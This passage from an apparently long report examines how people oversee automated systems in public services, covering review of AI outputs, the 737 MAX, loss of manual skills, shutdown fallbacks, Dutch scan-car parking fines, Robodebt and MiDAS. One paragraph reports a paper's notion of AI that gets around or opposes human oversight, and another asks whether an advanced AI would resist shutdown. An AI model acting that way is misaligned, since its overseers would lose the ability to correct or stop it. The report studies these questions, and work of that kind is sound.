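The relevant comparison depends on what a city is deciding. If staff do the work now and the city is considering giving them software, the first row applies, and it shows a benefit from adding software. If the city already has an automatic system that outperforms its staff and is considering adding a reviewer, the second row is closer, and it shows an average loss.

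The averages combine tasks with very different results, and only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI working alone. People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. This fits the evidence from Allegheny County, where the screeners added what they had learned from the call. Vaccaro and colleagues caution, however, that such patterns don't establish cause and effect.

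### Twelve false assumptions about oversight

Organisations often set up human review without checking whether reviewers can do the job. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses twelve assumptions behind this mistake in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). The table summarises them, with the EDPS's own examples.

| False assumption | Example of how it fails |
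|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected | In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker in Britain failed to detect signs of serious illness, such as heart attacks |
| Automation doesn't influence human judgement | Radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong |
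| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, often followed a score that predicted reoffending |
| Reviewers have the authority to disagree | An advisory group on Britain's 2020 exam-grading algorithm had no power to change its use |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic system before two fatal crashes |
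| Reviewers have a workable way to override | Polish job-centre advisers had too many cases, and some managers prohibited overrides |
| Explanations improve oversight | Simple explanations of wrong advice led clinicians to choose worse treatments |
| Oversight makes up for a poor system | Many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge unsafe advice from IBM's Watson for Oncology |
| Reviewers know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked training in how to interpret violence risk scores |
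| Reviewers are able to do the task | A safety driver was watching a television show when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
| Reviewers intend to prevent harm | Australian welfare staff sent out automated debt notices without proper review because managers prioritised volume |

These cases show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. The experiments directly support only some points on the list, mainly those about influence on judgement, combined performance and explanations. The Polish and Australian cases also show pressure from managers, which experiments usually leave out. An adviser who spots an error but isn't allowed to override it has a w of zero, however good their judgement is.

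### Testing the remedies

An organisation can't tell how well its reviewers are doing their job from how often they agree with the system. An external audit of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence in Spain, found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95 per cent of cases, according to the EDPS. That could mean that the recommendations were nearly always right, or that officers had stopped questioning them.

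Planted test cases can show whether reviewers catch errors, because the organisation already knows the right answers. In airport security, software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they caught each one. The EDPS recommends this method for keeping reviewers alert when real errors are rare, but gives no figures for how well it works.

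A city could test its alert reviewers in the same way, but it would need enough cases. With fifty planted errors, a measured catch rate of 30 per cent has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The tests should also include correct outputs, to measure how many the reviewer wrongly overrules. If a system is 95 per cent accurate and the reviewer catches 30 per cent of its errors, the reviewer must wrongly overrule fewer than about 1.6 per cent of correct outputs for review to improve accuracy. Measuring so small a rate takes several hundred cases. The city must also make sure that a planted gun alert can never reach the police.

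**Deciding before seeing the output** is one of the better-supported safeguards. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. Recording the first decision also lets the organisation count how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, takes this measure of automation bias from an earlier review. But in the West Point experiment, where everyone answered first, members of the public still followed nearly one in five pieces of wrong advice. Deciding first is also hard to arrange when an alert is the only reason anyone looks at a camera. If there is time, a reviewer could instead see the flagged clip without its label, among clips the software didn't flag.

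**Training on known errors** can reduce automation bias, according to research cited by the EDPS, but encountering errors alone may not be enough. Beck and colleagues showed half of their workers three wrong figures in a row at the start, and these workers caught no more of the later errors than the rest. In an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, researchers describe an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Training probably has to show staff which outputs were wrong and what evidence would have revealed the errors. For the emissions tables, this would mean teaching the accounting rules.

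**Explanations** have produced the most contradictory results. They made no difference to the Dutch police officers' trust and misled the clinicians in the EDPS's example, but in the 2026 meta-analysis people gained more from AI that explained its output. *Trusting the Tool* could explain some of this contradiction, because it reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. A box drawn around the supposed gun gives a reviewer something specific to check, while a list of the factors behind a person's risk score may sound convincing without helping anyone check whether the score is right.

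More time doesn't reliably help either. Earlier studies cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* have conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people rely more or less on automation. Among the online workers, the correlation between time spent and accuracy was close to zero. After adjusting for other differences, Beck and colleagues found that slower workers were more accurate overall, missing fewer errors but rejecting more correct figures. More time seems to help most when reviewers have something to look up, as the call screeners did.

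A second reviewer can help or do harm, depending on how the organisation combines the two opinions. Suppose a system is 95 per cent accurate and two reviewers, judging independently, each correct 30 per cent of its errors and wrongly change 5 per cent of its correct outputs, as in the first example. If either reviewer can overrule the system alone, they correct 51 per cent of its errors but wrongly change 9.75 per cent of its correct outputs, and accuracy falls to 88.3 per cent. If both must agree to overrule it, they correct 9 per cent of its errors and wrongly change 0.25 per cent of its correct outputs, and accuracy rises slightly, to 95.2 per cent.

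The EU requires two people to verify a biometric match, so either of them can block it. This rejects more correct matches, but it makes sense if stopping the wrong person is worse than missing the right one. A second opinion helps less if the second reviewer knows what the first decided, so the EDPS suggests that both judge at the same time without seeing each other's answer. Even then, two people looking at the same misleading image are likely to make the same mistake.

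## When people depend on the system they are meant to check

The call screeners in Allegheny County caught some of their tool's mistakes because they could open the original records. Supervisors of connected systems often have no other source to check against. Their screens show what the sensors reported and how the software interpreted it, so a fault that causes the system to make a mistake can also mislead the supervisor. Even a supervisor who spots the fault may be out of practice at running the equipment by hand, or may be unable to switch the system off without stopping an essential service.

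### Seeing through the system's own sensors

Suppose software runs the pumps that fill a town's water reservoir, and the level sensor sticks at "full". The software stops the pumps. The operator's screen uses the same sensor, so it shows a full reservoir and idle pumps, just as it would if everything were working. The operator has time, training and a working override, but can't tell from the screen that the override is needed.

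Safety engineers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for such weaknesses before an accident. The method treats accidents as failures of control and not only as the result of broken parts. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw the control loop, identify commands that could be unsafe, and work out why someone might give them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to AI systems with a human controller. The table applies STPA's four types of unsafe command to the reservoir.

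| Type of unsafe command | Example at the reservoir |
|---|---|
| A necessary command never comes | The operator leaves the pumps off because the screen shows a full reservoir |
| An unnecessary command causes harm | The sensor sticks at "empty", so the operator starts extra pumps and the reservoir overflows |
| A command comes at the wrong time | The operator restarts the pumps only after residents report dry taps |
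| A command lasts too long or ends too soon | The operator runs the pumps by hand but stops when the screen still shows "full" |

In STPA, a human controller acts on a "process model", their understanding of how the system works. This model can be wrong because of a bad reading, or because a software update changed the system's behaviour and nobody told the operator. Barrett and colleagues add that control often decays gradually. Staff become complacent after a long run without accidents, and weaknesses build up until some event exposes several together. Regular audits can find these weaknesses earlier. The paper's worked example is a hypothetical surveillance system, so it shows how to search for weaknesses but not how often they cause accidents.

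Adding a second sensor helps only if it can fail separately from the first. Suppose a shared fault, such as a bad software update, makes both sensors wrong with probability c. Otherwise, each is wrong independently with probability p. Then:

probability that both are wrong = c + (1 − c) × p²

If each sensor has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and there is no shared fault, both are wrong 1 time in 10,000. A 0.5 per cent chance of a shared fault raises this to about 1 in 200. Buying better sensors would then hardly help, because the shared fault accounts for nearly all of the risk.

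Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommend checking AI output against other evidence. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) suggests training staff to do this with voltage readings, vibration or temperature sensors, and their own senses. Staff at the reservoir, for example, could go and look at the water.

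### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and the software pushed the nose down repeatedly. MCAS was a control loop with the same weakness as the one at the reservoir, although it did not use machine learning.

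The faulty sensor also confused the pilots by setting off a stall warning and distorting the speed and altitude readings on one side of the cockpit. The pilots had a second set of instruments, so they were less dependent than the reservoir operator, but they had to work out which warnings were true while struggling to keep the nose up. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual before the first crash, so the Indonesian crew's process model, in STPA's terms, left out the software that was pushing the nose down.

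A different crew had faced the same fault on the same Indonesian aircraft the day before. They switched off the motor that MCAS used to move part of the tail, adjusted that part with a hand wheel, and landed safely. The Ethiopian pilots also switched off the motor but could not turn the wheel, probably because the aircraft's high speed put too much force on the tail. They turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Both crews had the hand wheel as a backup, but it worked only in the easier conditions. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors and limited how often and how strongly it could act.

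### Why automation makes emergencies harder

Automation can also deprive people of the practice they need to step in. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) made this argument about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation*, with examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes both jobs harder.

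An experienced operator who runs a plant by hand can move it to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and overcorrects, so the process swings around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. Yet operators usually take over when something has gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual. They also need to know what the plant has been doing. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have time to do this.

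Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. If a pump works harder to make up for a leak, the pressure looks normal until the pump can no longer keep up. And if a computer makes decisions faster than a person and uses more factors, the person can't check in real time whether it is following its rules.

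The first people to supervise an automated plant have often run it by hand, so the plant can rely for years on skills that their successors will never acquire. Shanghai's traffic police may now be relying on such skills, since many officers retimed traffic lights by hand before the software took over.

Better automation makes practice even rarer. Suppose the operators in a control room have to take over from the automation twice a year, and five teams share the shifts equally. Each team takes over about once every two and a half years. If an upgrade reduces the total to one takeover every two years, each team will take over about once every ten years. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

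### Evidence that AI users lose skills

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) cite recent evidence from other kinds of work, including three randomised trials by Liu and colleagues (2026). Participants answered fraction or reading questions with an AI assistant, which the researchers then removed without warning. In the fraction task, these participants then solved 57 per cent of the test problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had the assistant. They also gave up more often. Randomisation makes it likely that the assistant caused the gap, but some of the gap may reflect surprise or lower motivation rather than a lasting loss of skill.

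Chin and colleagues also cite a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in about 28 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in about 22 per cent of the examinations they did without AI. These were experienced professionals doing their real job, so their situation is closer to that of a city's operators. But the study compared results before and after AI was introduced, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. Neither study followed control-room staff or measured how quickly practice would restore the skill.

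Losing a skill doesn't always matter. Chin and colleagues point out that few people can light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but matches have made us better at lighting fires. They consider delegation harmless if the tool is reliable and the lost skill matters only in limited situations. For a city, it also matters whether the tool is likely to fail just when people need the skill. Traffic engineers can safely forget how to calculate signal timings if they have a good stored plan, but water staff who forget how to start a pump by hand will be unable to run it when the software is down and the town needs water.

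How people use AI may also matter. Randazzo and colleagues (2025), whose work Chin and colleagues summarise, studied management consultants who used generative AI. Those who gave it specific subtasks and kept the judgement to themselves improved their professional skills, while those who let it both do the analysis and evaluate it did not. This may be because more capable consultants kept more of the work.

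### When switching off costs too much

An authority may have the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off, but no workable way to run the service without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) discusses this problem in a study of extreme risks, but a local water company can face it too. Barrett and colleagues add that officials may hesitate for other reasons, such as lost revenue or the reputation they have staked on the project. The person responsible may therefore know that a shutdown is necessary and still not order it.

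A simple calculation shows how a fallback changes the decision. Let q be the probability that a suspected fault is real, H the harm if the system keeps running with that fault, and S the harm from stopping it. Stopping does less expected harm when:

q × H > S

If a suspected fault would cause €10 million of harm and stopping the service would cause €2 million, officials should stop the service only when they are more than 20 per cent sure the fault is real. If a manual fallback cuts the harm from stopping to €200,000, they can act at anything above 2 per cent. A fallback therefore allows officials to intervene on an early suspicion.

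A cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid on 23 December 2015 showed the value of manual operation. The attackers gained remote control of equipment at three regional electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. The companies then ran parts of their networks without normal remote control for some time.

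AI played no part in the attack, but the recovery depended on switches that still worked by hand and on having enough people nearby who knew how to use them. Automation can remove both. Manual operation did not prevent the attack, and it is too slow to replace automatic relays, but it suits work such as restoring supply. It would be less useful to a city that had let a supplier take over both the equipment and the expertise.

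### How failures spread between services

Sharma and Pursiainen warn that failures often spread through electricity and communications. A fallback may therefore depend on a service that fails at the same time. A long power cut can drain the batteries at mobile phone masts, making it harder for a control room to reach its repair crews. The crews may then get stuck in traffic because the signals are out, while pumps that need the same electricity stop filling the reservoir. In one real case, robotaxis blocked firefighters during a blackout in San Francisco.

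Services can also fail together without a physical link. Chin and colleagues cite figures showing that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of large language models through programming interfaces in 2025. If a water company, a bus operator and a hospital all plan their work with the same model, an outage could disrupt all three. The figure covers business software in general, not the control of pumps or signals, and CISA advises that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial equipment. For now, a shared outage seems more likely to disable planning and communication tools than to directly affect physical equipment such as valves.

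Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the number of safeguards is less informative than what each depends on. A city with a backup control room, a standby crew and an emergency hotline may have only one safeguard in practice if all three rely on the same mobile network.

### Losing control without the AI gaining it

Discussions of AI risk often describe loss of control as something an AI does to people, but Chin and colleagues start from what people can no longer do. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable and to achieve them reliably. This requires:

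- the ability to set goals and change them
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting
- enough capacity to deal with disturbances
- goals in each part of the system that fit those of the whole

If one of these fails, people lose some control, whether or not the AI gains any. At the reservoir, the operator has lost control of the water level, but the software doesn't control it either, because it relies on the same misleading sensor readings. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly ask whether people can still reverse a delegation in practice, not just whether they have a formal right to.

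Other researchers define loss of control by the AI's behaviour. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines it as a situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. The paper also describes the International AI Safety Report's distinction between passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions because of competitive pressure or strong trust in AI, and active loss of control, in which the AI behaves in ways that get around or oppose human oversight. The paper assesses evidence only on AI that seeks power, so its findings have little bearing on a utility whose staff have forgotten how to work without its software.

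Evidence from cities and infrastructure supports part of Chin and colleagues' view. Spain's grid operators lost control of the voltage while automatic equipment followed fixed settings, and no machine gained control of it. In both Spain and Ukraine, people regained control within a day, and AI was not to blame. These cases show that people can temporarily lose the ability to intervene without an AI taking over, but not that AI is gradually making city staff unable to run essential services. Studies of skill loss make such a decline plausible, but Shanghai's published figures, for example, cover vehicle speeds and response times, not whether officers could still manage the traffic lights without the software.

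Chin and colleagues' definition is also very broad. It covers a broken thermostat and a driver who has a heart attack, and they accept that people have been losing control in this sense for a long time. The breadth is useful to a water engineer, because dry taps are a problem whatever caused them. It is less helpful for judging whether an advanced AI would resist being switched off, which requires evidence about how that AI behaves.

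### Keeping the ability to intervene

To keep dependence from becoming permanent, Sienicki and Sienicki point to independent fallbacks, staff who keep their expertise, and tested changeover procedures. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand briefly in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. Operators can learn how a plant generally behaves on a very simple simulator, but they need an expensive, realistic one to learn to react quickly and accurately. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators also have to learn general ways of solving problems. Bainbridge also endorsed wiring the most important displays directly to their instruments, so that operators can still see them if the computer fails.

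Manual practice gives up some of the system's benefit even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose adaptive signals cut travel times by 9 per cent, about the average in the Florida corridors, and staff run them by hand for one hour in each of three daily shifts. If travel times return to their old level during those hours, the city loses an eighth of the benefit, and the average saving falls to just under 8 per cent. Practising at night would reduce this loss but would not prepare staff for the rush hour. On a power grid, hands-on practice could put customers at risk, so a realistic simulator may be worth its price.

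Independent sensors also cost money. If two sensors give different readings, operators may know there is a fault but not which reading is wrong. A third sensor allows a majority vote, but the vote is reliable only if the sensors don't share the same weakness. Extra sensors can also produce more false alarms, which take up operators' attention.

The largest cost is probably staff. A crew that can restore substations by hand must be paid every year, even if it has little emergency work in most years, and automation often saves money by cutting such jobs. Chin and colleagues describe how Klarna, a financial technology company, shrank its workforce and credited AI chatbots, then admitted it had gone too far and started hiring again. A city that discovers during a blackout that it has too few trained crews doesn't have the months that a company can take to rehire.

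CISA advises infrastructure operators to include in their emergency procedures ways to bypass or replace an AI system, and to negotiate contracts that let them disable AI features. The guidance is voluntary, and a written procedure doesn't prove that staff can carry it out. A city can test this by running the service without the system for several hours in a planned drill, first at a quiet time and later on a busy day. If officials think even a drill at a quiet time is too dangerous, they should not count on being able to switch the system off in an emergency.

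## How discretion and responsibility move from officials to system designers

A drill can show whether staff can still run a service without its software, but for many fines and benefits, few staff remain who have ever judged a case. Officials used to have discretion, the freedom to decide whether and how a rule applied in each case. The people who turn the rules into software now have much of that freedom.

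### From the street to the system

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this change through three stages in two Dutch agencies, one that paid student grants and one that collected traffic fines.

| Stage | Who settles the case | Student grants | Speeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street level | An official who deals with the person | Officials knew many applicants and estimated some parents' incomes themselves | A police officer could let a driver off with a warning |
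| Screen level | An official who enters data and rarely departs from the computer's result | By the early 1980s, officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's decision | From 1990, police staff entered camera data and a computer produced the fine |
| System level | The designers and lawyers who write the rules into software | Applicants enter their own data, and the system draws on tax and municipal records | Staff maintain and link the systems, and look at a case only if the driver appeals |

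Before automation, officials who decided on student aid could be unfair. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education. Officials also gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Software that has no data on cars or sewing treats such applicants alike, and it handles far more cases.

Before 1990, a Dutch prosecutor could reduce a speeding fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing. The new system had a fixed fine for each offence and allowed no exceptions, even for a good reason like this one.

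Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion has moved to system designers, who choose definitions, settle vague terms and decide which databases to link. The designers of the student grant system, for example, had to interpret the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation. A designer's misreading of a rule affects every applicant, while an official's affects only the cases that official handles. Bovens and Zouridis therefore treat the designers' choices as a form of legislation. They want parliament to review these choices, the public to have access to the decision rules, and people with unusual circumstances to be able to ask for a member of staff.

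Bovens and Zouridis describe large agencies that apply if-then rules to thousands of similar cases, and they leave open whether policing or teaching will change in the same way. They also cite research in which decisions were legally much better when software supported them fully. Most errors in that research occurred when the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily. They therefore suggest that the screen level may be the worst of the three levels.

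### A parking fine without an inspector

At least 40 Dutch municipalities check parking with scan cars, which photograph number plates as they drive past. One supplier says a scan car can check 1,200 vehicles an hour. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) surveyed nine municipalities for its report *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026). The table shows how a fine moves through the process and what an inspector on foot could have noticed.

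| Step | Choices, and who makes them | What an inspector might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Route | The municipality sets how often to check an area; a supplier may design the planning software; the enforcement team fixes the route | Confusing signs that explain why few people pay |
| Image | The supplier designs the cameras; the driver switches them on and off | Someone unloading a van or waiting for a passenger |
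| Number plate | The supplier designs the software that reads it | A dent that makes one character look like another |
| Rule | Officials decide which parking rights to link to a plate; the software looks the plate up in a national register | A disabled person's parking card, which belongs to a person and often isn't linked to a plate |
| Review | The municipality decides whether to send someone to the car; the supplier designs the screen; a reviewer chooses "fine" or "no fine" | Anything outside the photographs |
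| Fine | The municipality sets the payment period and any limit on repeated fines | That the same car already has a ticket from yesterday |
| Objection | The municipality decides who handles it and whether the driver must pay in the meantime | The driver's explanation, before there is a fine to object to |

Some of these seemingly technical choices affect who gets fined. One supplier's neural network plans routes partly by how likely they are to find non-payers, according to Mobiliteitsplatform. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that using past fines to direct patrols could lead to indirect discrimination, though suppliers say they also set a minimum patrol frequency for every district.

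Every municipality in the survey has a person review the result. Four do this entirely from an office, three send someone to the car in doubtful cases, and two always send someone. Employers set no time limit for office reviews, but the Amsterdam broadcaster AT5 reported that reviewers get through dozens of images a minute. Even at 20 a minute, a reviewer has three seconds for each image. Some screens show the car's registered colour and model, which can help the reviewer spot a misread plate but not whether the driver is unloading.

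Municipalities can write some judgement back into the rules, but only for exceptions that somebody has foreseen. Gemeente Den Haag (The Hague) says its instructions separate cases that clearly meet the criteria for a fine from unclear cases and exceptions. Under Gemeente Rijswijk's *Beleidsregels naheffingsaanslagen parkeren Rijswijk* (2022), officials are to hold back fines during a municipality-wide system failure.

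Six of the nine municipalities contract out the checks, the collection of fines, the handling of objections and the IT. Sometimes one company does all of this, so a driver may have to object to the company that issued the fine, even though the decision is still legally the municipality's.

Fast enforcement makes mistakes more expensive because the scan car may return before the driver learns of the first fine. A ticket under the windscreen wiper tells the driver the same day, while a letter takes days. One resident reported a new number plate, but the municipality failed to store the change properly, and the resident got nine wrongful fines and a wheel clamp. Some municipalities have automatic limits, such as one fine a day or an investigation after three fines in two weeks. Another municipality told the authority that it was up to residents to get in touch.

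Some of the harshness comes from an old law. Legally, a Dutch parking fine is a demand for unpaid tax, so a municipality can require payment within 14 days, whereas drivers have eight weeks to pay a traffic fine. When parliament debated this period in 1989, such demands were expected to go mainly to businesses. At the time of the survey, seven of the nine municipalities made drivers pay while an objection was pending. In one large city, a driver who got several fines in a day and missed the letters could owe about €1,000 within three weeks, including clamping and towing charges.

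Courts may also apply the rule strictly. In Zwolle, a man with two cars and a resident's permit activated the permit for the wrong plate and got fines of €81 on two consecutive days. The court held that he was responsible for activating the right plate, according to Gemeente.nu's *Vergunninghouder moet zelf juiste kenteken activeren* (2026).

### How many fines are wrong?

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens estimates that scan cars lead to between 3 and 5 million fines a year and that more than 10 per cent are wrongful. In the surveyed municipalities, every 1,000 scans led on average to 11 fines and 2 objections, 1 of which succeeded. The share of objections that succeeded varied between 40 and 62 per cent, according to Blik op Nieuws' *AP*.

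As with the police watch lists, accuracy figures can be misleading here. In one example, the authority assumes that for each successful objection, another driver pays a wrongful fine without objecting. Only 2 scans in 1,000 would then produce a wrongful fine, so the system looks 99.8 per cent accurate. But with 370 million scans a year, about 750,000 fines would be wrongful, or 15 per cent of all fines. A municipality could replace the authority's assumption with a real figure by checking a random sample of uncontested fines.

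The 10 per cent estimate could be too low, because it misses wrongful fines that nobody contested, or too high, because it includes some fines that officials waived out of leniency. LINDA. reports that Amsterdam in particular does this for people who paid but typed the wrong plate. The authority concludes that scan cars have sharply increased the share of wrongful fines, yet its study also says it has no data to compare scan cars with earlier enforcement. The number of wrongful fines has probably risen, because scan cars check many more vehicles, but it is unknown whether a fine from a scan car is more likely to be wrong than one from an inspector.

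Nobody at national level has taken charge of the problem of wrongful fines. In *Beantwoording Kamervragen van het lid Schilder (Groep Markuszower)*, the interior minister, Heerma (2026), told parliament that these fines were primarily a matter for municipalities and that drivers could always object. AutoWeek's *Scanauto's leggen massaal onterechte boetes op* reports that the association of municipalities said it did not supervise its members.

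### Robodebt

A wrongful parking fine usually costs a driver less than €100, but similar arrangements in welfare agencies have ruined people. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, compared tax records with the income that benefit recipients had reported every fortnight. Where the records gave only a total for a longer period, the scheme divided it evenly across the fortnights.

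Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Averaging makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits, when she earned nothing. If benefits fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight (a rule invented for this example), the software would calculate an overpayment of A$425 a fortnight, or A$5,525 in all, even though she owes nothing.

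The Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*. Some claims went back to 2010, so people had to find years-old payslips to prove they owed nothing.

People had several chances to stop the scheme. Staff could previously ask employers for records before raising a debt, but the new process left this to the recipient. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not change the scheme or appeal his decisions, though an appeal might have produced a binding ruling. It conceded only in November 2019, in a Federal Court test case.

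The royal commission that investigated the Robodebt scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission also linked the scheme to at least three suicides. In 2025 the Australian government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million, subject to court approval, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare*.

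### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims. From 2013 the authority used a risk model that learned from past cases to select applications for checking. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials who checked high-risk applications got no explanation of the scores. Investigators also targeted whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, a choice made by people rather than the model.

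The worst financial harm came after selection, when the authority demanded the whole year's benefit back from parents who could not prove that they had paid a small part of the childcare costs themselves. A missing receipt for a few hundred euros could lead to a debt of €10,000 or more.

Officials could have asked for the missing document or reduced the demand, but they believed the law gave them no choice. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could take individual circumstances into account. In 2020 a parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had violated basic principles of the rule of law and also criticised ministers, parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021. The data protection authority separately found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

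### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

In October 2013 the US state of Michigan introduced MiDAS, software that compared unemployment claims with employers' records. When the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the software could record a finding of fraud. Claimants found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits along with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

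The state used MiDAS to accuse about 40,000 people of fraud in two years. It later reviewed 22,427 cases that the software had decided alone and found no fraud in 93 per cent of them. Where staff had played some part, 44 per cent of the fraud findings were wrong. Staff involvement seems to have reduced errors, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and a 44 per cent error rate is still very bad.

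An employee could have phoned the claimant or the employer before the state made an accusation, but the agency had laid off about a third of its staff when it introduced the system. In 2015, after claimants sued, the agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases alone. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages for due process violations, and the state settled for $20 million.

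### What software caused and what policy caused

To separate the two causes, it helps to ask what would have happened if clerks had applied the same rules by hand.

| Case | What policy caused | What software added |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | The use of averages as proof; the demand that recipients disprove the debt; the failure to act on legal warnings | Enough capacity to apply the rule to hundreds of thousands of people |
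| Dutch childcare benefits | The demand for a full year's money after a small error; the use of nationality as a risk indicator | A hidden selection of whom to check, and a score without reasons |
| Michigan | The severe penalties; the treatment of silence as evidence of fraud; the staff cuts | Accusations based on mismatched data, before anyone had looked at the case |

Better code would not have fixed Robodebt, because the software averaged incomes as the policy required. Clerks could also have done this unlawful averaging, but far more slowly, and some would probably have questioned the results. The Michigan case comes closest to a software failure, but officials had decided that a mismatch and an unanswered questionnaire were enough to establish fraud. In the Dutch case, a perfectly fair selection model would have spread the checks more evenly among parents, but those who made small mistakes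 would still have faced enormous debts.

### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame can wrongly fall on the human nearest to a system, even if they barely controlled it. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. The term "moral crumple zone" comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

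The fatal Uber test drive of 2018 is a common example. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge the company. Federal investigators faulted the driver's inattention, but they criticised Uber for poor safety management and for failing to guard against such inattention. The driver was partly to blame, but the company had created a job in which someone was likely to fail.

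The Kenwood High School principal who missed the cancellation of a gun alert may be another example. Blaming her alone would leave out the people who designed the alert and decided who should receive it.

Ben Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019) explains how organisations make people liable for decisions they don't control. Wagner uses "quasi-automation" for systems that are automatic in practice but include a person who rubber-stamps the result. He judges whether a reviewer has real influence by asking whether they have enough time, suitable qualifications, the relevant information and the authority to change the outcome. A parking reviewer with three seconds and two photographs has the authority to cancel a fine but lacks the time and information to know when to do so. The Dutch officials who received unexplained risk scores had a similar problem. Their signatures made it look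 as if a person had decided each case, though nobody had fully considered it.

### Records that make responsibility traceable

To assign responsibility fairly, an investigator must know what each organisation contributed. This is difficult in connected systems because data passes between companies that can't inspect each other's equipment. *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (Norval, Cobbe and Singh, 2021) proposes "reviewability", which means keeping records that let outsiders examine the whole process, including the human decisions around it. The table applies the idea to a disputed parking fine.

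| Organisation | What it should record | What the record would help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Device maker | Camera model, settings, known weaknesses, faults and repairs | Whether the camera could have captured the relevant detail |
| Network operator | When data left and arrived, and any loss or outage | Whether a payment reached the register too late |
| Model provider | Software version, test results, the plate it read and its confidence | Whether the software misread the plate |
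| Parking contractor | What the reviewer saw, for how long, and what they chose | Whether the review was real |
| Municipality | The rule in force, who approved it, risk assessments, contracts, objections and corrections | Whether the error came from policy, and who knew about it |

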